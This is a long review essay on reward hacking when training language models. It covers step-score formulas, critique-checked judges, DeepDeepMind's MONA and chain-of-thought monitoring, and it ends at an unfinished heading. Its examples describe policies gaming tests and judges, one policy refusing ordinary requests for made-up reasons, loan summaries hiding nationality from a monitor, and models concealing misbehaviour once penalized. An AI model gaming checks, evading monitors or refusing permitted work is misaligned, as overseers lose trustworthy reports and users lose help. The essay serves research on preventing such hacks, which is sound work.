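The restriction made more difference than the formula. According to the paper's abstract, VeriGate improves average accuracy by about 20% for this policy, but that figure is an average of relative improvements. The gain over the answer check is 3.0 percentage points, and about two-thirds of it comes from one benchmark, AMC. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the gain is 1.6 points.

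Agrawal and colleagues also tested for hacking on problems that an earlier policy had always failed. They scored the trained policies' answers with the Qwen process reward model used in training and a *Math-Shepherd* model that the policies had never trained on.

| Policy trained on | Qwen score | *Math-Shepherd* score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
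| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The first policy had learned to get high scores from one scorer but not the other, which is a good sign of hacking. Scorers whose labels come from different sources may detect hacking better than Choudhury's, which had all learned from parts of the same data. The comparison is weaker evidence for the paper's suggestion that VeriGate improved reasoning, because both policies solved equally few problems and *Math-Shepherd* models are poor at finding errors.

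The paper also proves that VeriGate is unaffected by any trick that shifts or rescales the rewards of all steps in a group equally. This protection is limited because if only some of the sampled answers use a trick, their scores rise above the others and training reinforces it. The method also relies on the scorer for the hardest problems, where the paper's measurements show that the scores track correctness less closely.

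A related proposal, *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compares the step scores of right answers only with each other, and does the same for wrong answers. Fluent reasoning can then raise one wrong answer above another, but cannot make wrong answers as a group look better.

### Where there is no answer to check

Most of these methods depend on known answers, though not all to the same extent.

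| Method | Need for known answers |
|---|---|
| PURE | None in the basic version, which policies eventually hacked; a tenth of the problems in the more stable version |
| CRM | None while the policy trains, but the reward model learned from them |
| Potential-based shaping | Every problem |
| PAPO | Every problem, plus a reference solution for the judge |
| VeriGate | Every problem |

PURE's result with 800 known answers is the most hopeful for developers who can check only a small part of a policy's work, but it may not be reliable. In the EPFL team's similar experiments, checking answers for a tenth of the data did not prevent collapse. With only 80 known answers, PURE averaged 48.3%, no better than the ordinary answer check. Cheng and colleagues also took the problems with and without known answers from the same collection, so their result doesn't show whether checkable mathematics problems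 would stop a policy from gaming its scores on other kinds of work.

CRM comes closest to working without an answer check. Zhang and colleagues also tested it outside mathematics, on exam questions in biology, business, health, history and physics, where it chose right answers slightly more often than an ordinary process reward model. But these questions had known answers, and the researchers did not train a policy on the scores.

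Ought's original example was a forecast of a policy's effects decades ahead, which cannot be checked in time. For such tasks, shaping has no outcome reward to protect, PAPO has no way to select which answers to compare, and VeriGate would have only its step scores. Changing the training rule is therefore not enough, and developers need a judge that is harder to fool.

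## Does checking the critique make the judge more reliable?

Developers usually reward critique-based models only for correct verdicts, as with DeepSeek-GRM, so false claims in a critique can go unpunished. Since late 2025, several teams have also rewarded judges for the quality of their critiques. These judges write better critiques and usually give more accurate verdicts, but it is much less clear that they are harder for policies to game.

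### Right score, invented fault

DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a language model that DeepSeek later trained to check them, called a verifier. It reads a problem and a proof, with no reference solution, lists any faults and gives a score. Like PAPO's judge, it gives 1 to a rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with small errors or gaps, and 0 to one with a fatal error. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's first reward was

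R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

R_format is 1 if the response contains both a summary of faults and a score, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an expert gave a proof 0.5 because it skips a case. A verifier that also gives 0.5, but reports a division by zero that isn't in the proof, earns a reward of 1 × 1 = 1, so training doesn't discourage it from inventing errors.

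To fix this, the team added meta-verification, which means checking whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's critiques, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict their grades. The verifier's reward became

R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade, from 0 to 1. Because the terms multiply, an invented fault can now reduce the reward to zero even when the score is right.

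On proofs held back from training, meta-verification raised the average quality of the verifier's critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 but left the accuracy of its scores unchanged. The meta-verifier also produced these quality ratings, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so part of the rise could itself be reward hacking. Expert grades for critiques written before and after that training would be better evidence.

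### Rewarding an author who admits mistakes

The team then used the verifier as the reward model for a policy that writes proofs. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, this policy tended to declare its proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded it for both the proof and the self-assessment:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z), where R_Z = R_score × R_meta

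R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. In R_Z, R_score measures how closely the policy's score for its own proof matches the verifier's, and R_meta is a grade for the written self-assessment.

A half-correct proof receives 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38. If the policy reports the fault and scores the proof 0.5, its self-assessment can add up to 0.24, for a total of 0.62. If it scores the proof as perfect, R_score is only 0.5, so the self-assessment can add at most 0.12, for a total of 0.50. It will usually add less, because a self-assessment that overlooks the fault should also receive a low grade. The table shows the highest possible reward in each case.

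| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy gives itself 1 | Policy gives itself 0.5 | Policy gives itself 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The weights also prevent the policy from earning a high reward by writing a bad proof and admitting its faults. A perfect proof with the worst possible self-assessment earns 0.76, more than a half-correct proof with an honest self-assessment. The policy's best strategy is to find and fix as many faults as possible before finishing.

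These incentives depend on the verifier's accuracy. If the verifier misses a fault in a proof, it gives the proof 1. A policy that detected the fault and scored its own proof 0.5 would then earn at most 0.88, but it could earn 1.00 by not reporting the fault.

### Checking each proof many times

As the policy improves, its mistakes become subtler, and the verifier needs new labelled proofs to learn from. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

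1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each critique that reports a fault several times, and a majority of these assessments decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough confirmed critiques give the lowest score that any critique gave, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no reported fault holds up, the label is 1. Unclear cases go to experts or out of the dataset.

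This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. The team says the procedure's labels agreed well with expert judgments but gives no figure.

Repeated checking makes the verifier more likely to find a real fault. If each check has a 20% chance of finding it, at least one of 16 independent checks will find it 97% of the time. But if each check also has a 5% chance of reporting a fault in a sound proof, at least one of the 16 will do so 56% of the time. The loop uses the meta-verifier to reject these false reports.

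How often verifiers make mistakes depends on the model. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) rejected a proof if any of several checks reported a fault. With GPT-5-mini and up to seven checks, this raised the share of flawed olympiad proofs caught from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of sound proofs accepted from 92% to 85%. Majority voting hardly helped, since a fault that only one check in five finds will usually be outvoted.

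The researchers then read cases in which a verifier had rejected a proof that the dataset labelled correct. Of the 20 rejections by Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model, 18 were baseless, compared with only 2 of 20 by GPT-5. Nine of GPT-5's other 18 rejections identified critical errors that the dataset's annotators had missed. So invented faults seem to be mainly a problem with weaker verifiers, at least in competition mathematics.

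For each problem, DeepSeek's finished system started with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, then rewrote the best proofs in response to the critiques for up to 16 rounds. Experts judged the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120; the best human score was 90.

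The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and for the other problems the policy usually identified real faults in its own work. A user could therefore have judged fairly well which proofs to trust. But the results come from the whole system and a lot of computation, so they don't show how much meta-verification contributed.

### Who checks the checker?

The meta-verifier is also a learned model, so a judge could learn to fool it too, and a third model added to check the second would have the same weakness. Shao and colleagues reply that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and that models need fewer examples to learn it. In the water tank problem, a reader who has been told that step 2 cancels digits instead of common factors only has to check whether it does, while a reader looking for mistakes has to consider everything that might be wrong with each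 of the three steps.

Checking a critique can catch false accusations, but it is less useful for finding missed faults. A critique that reports no faults gives the meta-verifier nothing specific to check, so judging it means searching the whole proof again. DeepSeek's system relies on expert scores and repeated checks to catch what the verifier misses. Missed faults are also the more serious problem when a policy is training against the judge, because the policy would learn to exploit them.

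Checking critiques is also harder outside mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) labelled 49 critiques of ordinary chatbot answers as sound or flawed and tested whether language models could identify the sound ones. Each model graded the critiques twice, first unaided and then by comparing their main points with those of a human-written critique of the same answers.

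| Model | Unaided | Compared with a human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 73% |

These figures are rough because they come from 49 examples, but the gaps are large. One likely reason for the gaps is that a critique of a chatbot answer can be true but unrelated to why people preferred the other answer. A model that checks only whether a critique is true will accept an accurate complaint about tone, even if tone had nothing to do with people's preference.

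### Using people's reasons as the standard

If models are poor at grading such critiques unaided, developers can use human critiques as the standard. Such checks seem necessary, since Wang and colleagues found flawed critiques behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those from a specialised 7-billion-parameter reward model. In one example, a judge chose the better of two answers about the French Revolution for its structure and called both factually correct. The human critic had chosen the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

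They trained judges with GRPO and this reward:

- 0 for a wrong verdict
- 1 for a right verdict
- 1 + λ for a right verdict whose critique matches the human one with an F1 above 0.5

λ is a constant between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bonus. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's points that match a human point, with recall, the share of the human points that the judge found.

The team had first based the bonus on recall alone, and the judge learned to write very long lists of complaints. If a person made four points and the judge makes 20 that include all four, recall is 1, but precision is 0.2 and F1 only 0.33. Switching to F1 stopped this, but late in long training runs the judge kept repeating the same criticisms, and its bonus rose while its verdicts got worse. The researchers then told the model that compares the critiques to check for repetition first. Both episodes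 support the objection that a judge can learn to exploit whatever grades its critiques.

Human critiques are expensive, so the team also trained a model to predict the reward for comparisons that had no human critique. This model had to keep learning from new human-graded examples while the judge trained, because a version that stopped learning became steadily less accurate. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the bonus. The paper reports the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match the seven individual scores.

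Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, multiply the two parts of the reward instead of adding them:

reward = match with human reasons × correctness of the verdict (0 or 1)

A judge that gives the right verdict but no matching reasons therefore gets no reward. GPT-5 split people's written explanations into separate points, and another model matched these one to one with the judge's reasons, so that a single vague complaint could not count several times. Matches also count for more when they come earlier in the judge's list. If a judge lists five reasons and the first and third match a person's four-point list, the first factor is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If only the last two match, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or about 0.16.

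They also used the matching to compare 19 existing models. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini agreed with people's verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini found only about half as many of people's reasons. In one case, the models compared two sets of short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both models chose the right set. o3 noticed that the other set broke the limit and never named the product, while o3-mini praised the winner's emojis and its label "Under 100 Characters". The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", but that term usually describes a model hiding its real aims, and nothing here suggests that o3-mini was doing so.

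The training experiment compared this reward with one for verdicts alone.

| Measure | Before training | Reward for verdicts | Reward for verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons found, mixed tasks | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Human reasons found, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Rewarding verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse than before training. The evidence for this is clearer than the evidence on whether rewarding answers teaches policies bad reasoning, because the researchers also measured the starting model and changed only the reward between the two judges. During training, both judges received almost the same reward for their verdicts, so a developer who tracked only verdicts would not have seen the difference in their reasons.

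Training the judge on reasons as well as verdicts did improve its accuracy on harder tests. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, a 30-billion-parameter judge trained on both was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the one trained on verdicts alone. On RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors and stylistic bias, the figures were 87.1% and 84.9%. When the team rewarded reasons alone, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

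*EnGRICH* tries to get more out of a small number of human critiques. Its training data had 12,000 comparisons with a human critique and 48,000 with only a verdict. From the first group, a model learned to write a list of the key points that a good critique of two given answers should make, and it then wrote such lists for the second group as well. Another model marks each key point as correctly made, missing or wrong, and the critique's score is

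2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e are the numbers of points in those three categories. A critique that makes three points correctly, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. If every sampled verdict on a comparison is wrong, the judge sees the marked list and tries again, without being told the right verdict.

A 12-billion-parameter judge averaged 70.3% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4% when it was trained on verdicts alone. Removing only the reward for critique quality raised the share of right verdicts with flawed critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%. But the formula counts only the points on the list, so it doesn't penalise a judge that makes all of them and then invents an extra fault. DeepSeek's meta-verifier is meant to penalise invented faults.

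### Rewarding critiques that help the writer

A critique can be judged by whether it matches human critiques or by whether it helps someone improve the answer. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), a critic comments on a policy's draft and the policy revises it. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, then reads the task, draft, critique and revision. It scores the critic from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the policy followed the advice and whether that aspect of the answer improved. This score is the critic's reward.

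The researchers compared this reward with two simpler ones. Rewarding only better revisions can reward a critique that the policy ignored, and rewarding only good-looking critiques can reward advice that the policy can't use. The table shows how much one revision raised the average score on WritingBench, a writing benchmark scored out of 100. The drafts averaged 72.3 before revision.

| Feedback for the revision | Gain |
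|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| Critic rewarded for good-looking critiques | 1.9 |
| Critic rewarded for better revisions | 2.1 |
| Critic with the full reward | 2.8 |
| The same critic's feedback on a different draft | 0.6 |

The last row shows that the policy was using the content of the critique, since it did worse with feedback written for another draft than with no feedback. By contrast, changing the critique hardly changed the score in the critique-then-score models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2025.

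After the policy had also trained on the revisions, it scored 76.0 with the full reward and 75.6 and 75.2 with the simpler ones, so the choice of reward made little difference. Improving the critic and the policy in turns raised the score to 76.7. Language models gave all of these scores, but people who compared answers to 50 prompts agreed with the main results, preferring the trained policy on 42 prompts and the original on three. Kim and colleagues had the critic give advice, not scores, so their experiment doesn't test whether a policy could game the critic.

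### Can a policy still fool a judge that explains itself?

During training, policies have exploited reward models that write out a check before scoring. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy added a second problem to its answers, and the reward model checked that problem instead of the assigned one and gave full marks. Accuracy fell almost to zero while the reward reached its maximum. With other ways of combining the scores, policies exploited the number of steps, as they had with ordinary step scorers.

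Two studies from 2026 trained policies with judges that reason first and judges that don't, to test whether the reasoning judges are harder to exploit. They reached opposite results.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller reasoning and non-reasoning judges on its labels. The smaller judges then scored policies on general requests. On a fixed test, both kinds agreed with the gold judge about equally well. In policy training, however, every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up with a near-perfect score from that judge and a falling score from the gold judge. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed this. Policies trained with reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from the gold judge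 too.

When the researchers then read roughly 100 answers from their best-performing policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they found that it had learned to consistently refuse ordinary requests for made-up reasons and add text endorsing the refusal. The gold judge had scored these answers as successes, and only human readers noticed the problem. The same strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark, where the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing.

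In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their gold judge was trained on votes on Reddit stories and gave its verdict without reasoning. The smaller reasoning judges agreed with it more often on a fixed test than the non-reasoning ones, but policies trained with the non-reasoning judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average difference was 126 Elo points, equivalent to a win rate of about 67%. Even within one run, a reasoning judge saved at 79% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82% accuracy.

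In both studies, the winning judges resembled the gold judge. Liu and colleagues used a gold judge that reasons, and their reasoning judges had learned from its written reasoning. When they trained reasoning judges without it, policies hacked them in the usual way. Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge that doesn't reason, and they acknowledge that it may share preferences with the non-reasoning judges. When a different model compared 80 pairs of their stories, it chose those from non-reasoning judges 42 times, which is close to chance. Those stories may not have been good either, since 94% of them began with the same line in one setting. Neither study therefore shows which kind of judge leads to better answers by human standards.

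Neither study trained a policy on an ordinary pairwise preference model. A non-exhaustive search found no experiment that compared such a model with a critique-writing judge in training and measured true quality. DeepSeek said in its report on its 2024 model DeepSeek-V3 that including the reasoning behind each preference in the reward model's training data helped reduce reward hacking, but it published no test of this.

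There is some evidence that a judge trains better policies when its critiques are checked than when only its verdicts are rewarded. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the policy trained with the critique-checked judge scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, compared with 62.0% for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the policy trained with the critique-checked judge won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, averaged over four judge models, and its answers were shorter. But language models did all the scoring, on the same benchmark where the refusing policy had scored higher than it deserved.

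*EnGRICH* includes one test that a policy can't pass by fooling a judge. In IFEval, a program checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit. The original policy passed on 84.8% of 541 prompts. Training with a verdict-only judge lowered this to 83.7%, while training with the EnGRICH judge raised it to 87.1%. The two trained policies differ by 18 prompts, and following such instructions is only a small part of answering well. Training also lasted only 100 steps, whereas the policies that learned to fool reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores rose sharply.

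## Approving each action to prevent cheating over several steps

Some reward hacks need at least two actions to get a high reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind call these multi-step reward hacks. For example, a coding agent that writes its own tests can make them very easy, then write poor code that passes them all. A judge may find nothing wrong with either action, since each test is correct and the code does pass.

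Better critiques would help here only if the judge could see what the easy tests were for. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed a remedy that doesn't depend on this. It changes which earlier actions a reward can reinforce.

### Why ordinary training rewards the setup

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to choose each action based on its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected after it. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) replaces the later rewards with approval, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on.

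| Training | What the policy maximizes when it chooses an action at step i |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | r(i) + expected value of [γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + …] |
| MONA | r(i) + approval(i) |

Here r(i) is the reward for step i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. A step ends when the policy gets a reward or a response it can react to, so an agent's step is usually a whole turn, not a line of reasoning.

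Suppose a coding agent first writes tests, for which its only reward is approval, and then writes code, for which its reward is the share of those tests that the code passes. The table uses invented numbers and sets γ to 1.

| | Thorough tests | Ten copies of one easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for the tests | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Reward for the code | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Share of hidden tests the code passes | 60% | 10% |

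Ordinary training compares total reward across both steps, so it reinforces writing easy tests. MONA compares only the first-step rewards, 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.7 for easy ones, so it reinforces the thorough ones. At the second step, MONA trains the agent to write code that passes whatever tests it has, but the extra reward from easy tests doesn't reinforce the earlier choice to write them.

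To prevent this hack under ordinary training, the overseer would have to lower its approval of the easy tests below 0.5, which requires recognizing how much damage they can do. Under MONA, it only has to approve of them less than the thorough tests. If it approved of both equally, training would not favour either, and if it preferred the easy tests, perhaps because they look tidier, MONA would teach the agent to write them.

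Scoring every step doesn't by itself prevent cheating over several steps, because the step scores are usually added up, so a step that sets up a later cheat still gets credit for it. A process reward model could supply the approval that MONA needs, but the developer would have to stop later scores from counting towards earlier steps.

### Easy tests, slanted summaries and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let later rewards affect earlier steps. The comparisons isolate the effect of this difference, but they don't show how MONA compares with training on a pairwise preference model.

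The first environment resembled the example above. The policy, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was already too good at the programming problems to improve much, so the team told it to act as a "bad programmer" and write incorrect solutions. It wrote ten tests for each problem, and another copy of Gemini scored the tests on validity and correctness but not on coverage. The policy then wrote code and was rewarded for the fraction of its own tests that the code passed, minus a penalty for length.

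After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained policy was cheating heavily. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Later in training, its code usually returned a constant. The policy trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less recorded reward than the other policy but passed more hidden tests, and this pattern held over ten training runs with each method.

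In the second environment, Gemini summarized a loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. The team had built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was

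0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The policy trained with MONA reached roughly this limit. The ordinarily trained policy scored well above it and rarely triggered the monitor, because it had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of applications, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, which meant "accept" in this data, the summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When she was English, it described her margin as extremely low and in need of careful consideration. Changing only the nationality sharply reduced the ordinarily trained policy's performance, but not the MONA-trained policy's.

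The monitor probably did not teach the policy to hide nationality. In one experiment the team accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the results hardly changed. They suspect that Gemini already tended to avoid the subject. *Do models say what they learn?*, which did not test MONA, reports similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to base loan decisions on attributes such as nationality but rarely mentioned them in its reasoning.

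The third environment was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. By pushing one box in front of the camera first, the agent could get both boxes into the hole and earn two rewards. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from data that DeepMind had released for a neural-network version of this agent:

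| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These figures confirm what DeepMind reported, but they don't come from an independent repeat of the training.

Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to train an agent that already blocked the camera every time. The training removed this habit in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. This suggests that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

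All three environments were built to contain a profitable hack that training could find, so they can't show how often such hacks arise in ordinary work. The two with language models were also only two steps long. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have colluded to win them cheaply. Under ordinary training, the agents explored collusion but never settled on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

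### The price of relying on foresight

In the loan and coding tasks, MONA's lower recorded reward was not a real loss, because the extra reward came from cheating. MONA does hurt performance when the overseer can't see why a strategy is good. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have disapproved of the move, and MONA would have trained the program not to play it.

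A policy can still become better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for a chess move is a coach's exact chance of winning if the coach took over after that move. An agent that always picks the highest-rated move will play at least as well as the coach, and better if the coach sometimes picks a lower-rated one. Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. They also prove that MONA finds a best possible policy if the approval equals the reward that such a policy would go on to collect.

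These theorems measure success by the recorded reward, which may be flawed. An overseer who predicted a flawed reward perfectly would approve the first step of a hack, because the hack increases that reward. The overseer has to judge progress towards what the developer wants instead. This was easy in the camera environment because the team computed the approval from a policy that already behaved as intended, but a developer who had such a policy would have little need to train another.

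The team then added random noise to the approval to imitate a worse overseer, and varied the horizon, which is how many steps ahead training took rewards into account. With accurate approval, a one-step horizon was enough for the intended behaviour. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but longer horizons also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, the team found a horizon at which the agent did well without cheating.

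Finding that horizon is harder when nobody knows what the hack looks like. In a modified version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it cheated. A developer who doesn't know how many steps a hack would take can only choose a short horizon and accept the loss in performance.

Heath tested a more realistic overseer, which had to learn what to approve. Two simple classifiers used data from sampled attempts to estimate how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to lead to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts.

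This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had a single run. As Heath notes, an agent that can hardly do anything has little opportunity to cheat. One of the classifiers also had to learn to recognize hacking, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that the overseer can't recognize. A non-exhaustive search found no other replication and no test of MONA on language-model agents doing long tasks.

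For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to look for reward hacking and correct it while they could still detect it. They recommended MONA only for later systems or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

### Approval that depends on results

Checking an overseer's predictions against what actually happens can bring the hack back, as an experiment in the loan environment showed. To score a summary, the team gave it to a frozen copy of the model, let that copy make the decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval. The policy was still optimized for one step at a time, but it learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy would decide based on nationality. This happened because the approval now rewarded whatever led to a high score, whether or not anyone understood why.

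Many step scorers also learn from results. Examples include Choudhury's scorer for game-playing agents and those trained with *Math-Shepherd*, which Farquhar and colleagues list among the methods that MONA rules out. MONA would allow labels from people who judge whether a step makes sense. Cheating over several steps is less of a danger in mathematics, where an early step can't change how a program checks the final answer, than for an agent that can influence its own tests.

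Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Limits the policy to plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the policy continues | Limits the policy to plans that the overseer can understand |
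| The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that a hack will pay and not mention it |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | The policy can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The policy finishes the task in a simulator | The policy can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| The policy finishes the task in reality | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

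The main language-model experiments used the second method. The loan experiment with the frozen copy is closest to the fourth. The order of the other methods is based on argument, because nobody has compared the full range of methods in a realistic task.

### Cheating within a single step

MONA removes a policy's incentive to set up later rewards, but not its incentive to make the current action look good. Farquhar and colleagues prove both points in a formal model of incentives. In the coding environment, for example, the policy could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected output. This takes only one step once the tests exist, so MONA doesn't prevent it. The length penalty reduced the incentive to write such code, but it is a fix for a known hack, and MONA was supposed to make such fixes less necessary.

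A policy can easily game a learned judge within a single step. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained policies for conversation on the scores of a preference model. Some policies wrote single replies and others took part in whole conversations. In both cases, the score kept rising while performance on a separate benchmark, MindEval, improved and then declined. Both kinds of policy used some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once. Scoring turns with a process reward model may be no safer, since training on such scores collapsed after only 30 steps in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025). Neither experiment used MONA, but MONA's approval could come from judges like these.

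Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, and that developers should make steps small enough to evaluate. This is plausible when each step is a click or a file edit. It is less convincing when a model writes a long program in one step, because that step may contain the whole hack. Smaller steps also make it harder for the overseer to judge how useful each action is, because each one is further from the final result.

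MONA also can't rule out multi-step hacks. Each action in a hack might happen to be the one the overseer likes best. A policy might also have picked up a goal earlier in training that it pursues over many steps, even though MONA doesn't reward it for doing so.

For agents that write their own tests, there is another way to remove the incentive. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, split the work between two models with opposing aims. One writes code and earns more when it passes tests, while the other writes tests and earns more when the code fails them. In the simplest case, the test writer's reward is

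0.5 × share of valid tests + 0.5 × share of tests that the code fails

The test writer gets a reward of 0.5 for valid tests that the code always passes and 0.7 if the code fails 40% of them, so the writer gains nothing by making them easy. Coding models trained this way did at least as well as models trained on tests written by people.

The method needs a correct solution to every training problem to check the tests. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains one model to write both code and tests, likewise relies on known correct tests to avoid rewarding trivial ones. MONA doesn't need a known solution, but it needs an overseer who can tell whether a test is useful before seeing the results.

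## Should a model's private reasoning be graded at all?

An overseer who approves or rejects each action has to work out what the action is for. The clearest evidence is often the private reasoning a model writes before it acts. Supporters of leaving that reasoning ungraded argue that people can learn more from it if training never rewards the model for making it look good.

### Why ungraded reasoning is informative

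OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect private reasoning to be revealing. Developers train a model's visible answers to be helpful and harmless, but they don't punish the model for what it writes in private. Training also favours reasoning that helps the model reach a high-scoring answer, so the reasoning tends to include the considerations behind that answer.

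In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to monitor one of the company's reasoning models during training. A monitor that read the model's reasoning as well as its actions caught far more cheating than one that saw only the actions. The model often stated its plan outright, with phrases such as "Let's hack". The researchers also found that penalizing a model for bad thoughts can teach it to hide them while it continues to misbehave.

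They advised developers not to put strong training pressure on private reasoning, and to be extremely cautious even with light pressure. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued for a stricter rule, that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several laboratories, called monitorability fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

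To measure monitorability, OpenAI built 13 evaluations. In some, researchers change something about the task, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer. Others test whether it can tell which method a model used, or whether the model cheated. The score multiplies two rates:

monitorability score = share of real cases the monitor flags × share of other cases it clears

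If a monitor detects 80% of the attempts that relied on a hint and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0.

In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, although monitors did badly on one test of whether a model was flattering the user. Monitorability changed little during two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, in which the company did not intend to grade the reasoning.

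### Accidental grading at OpenAI

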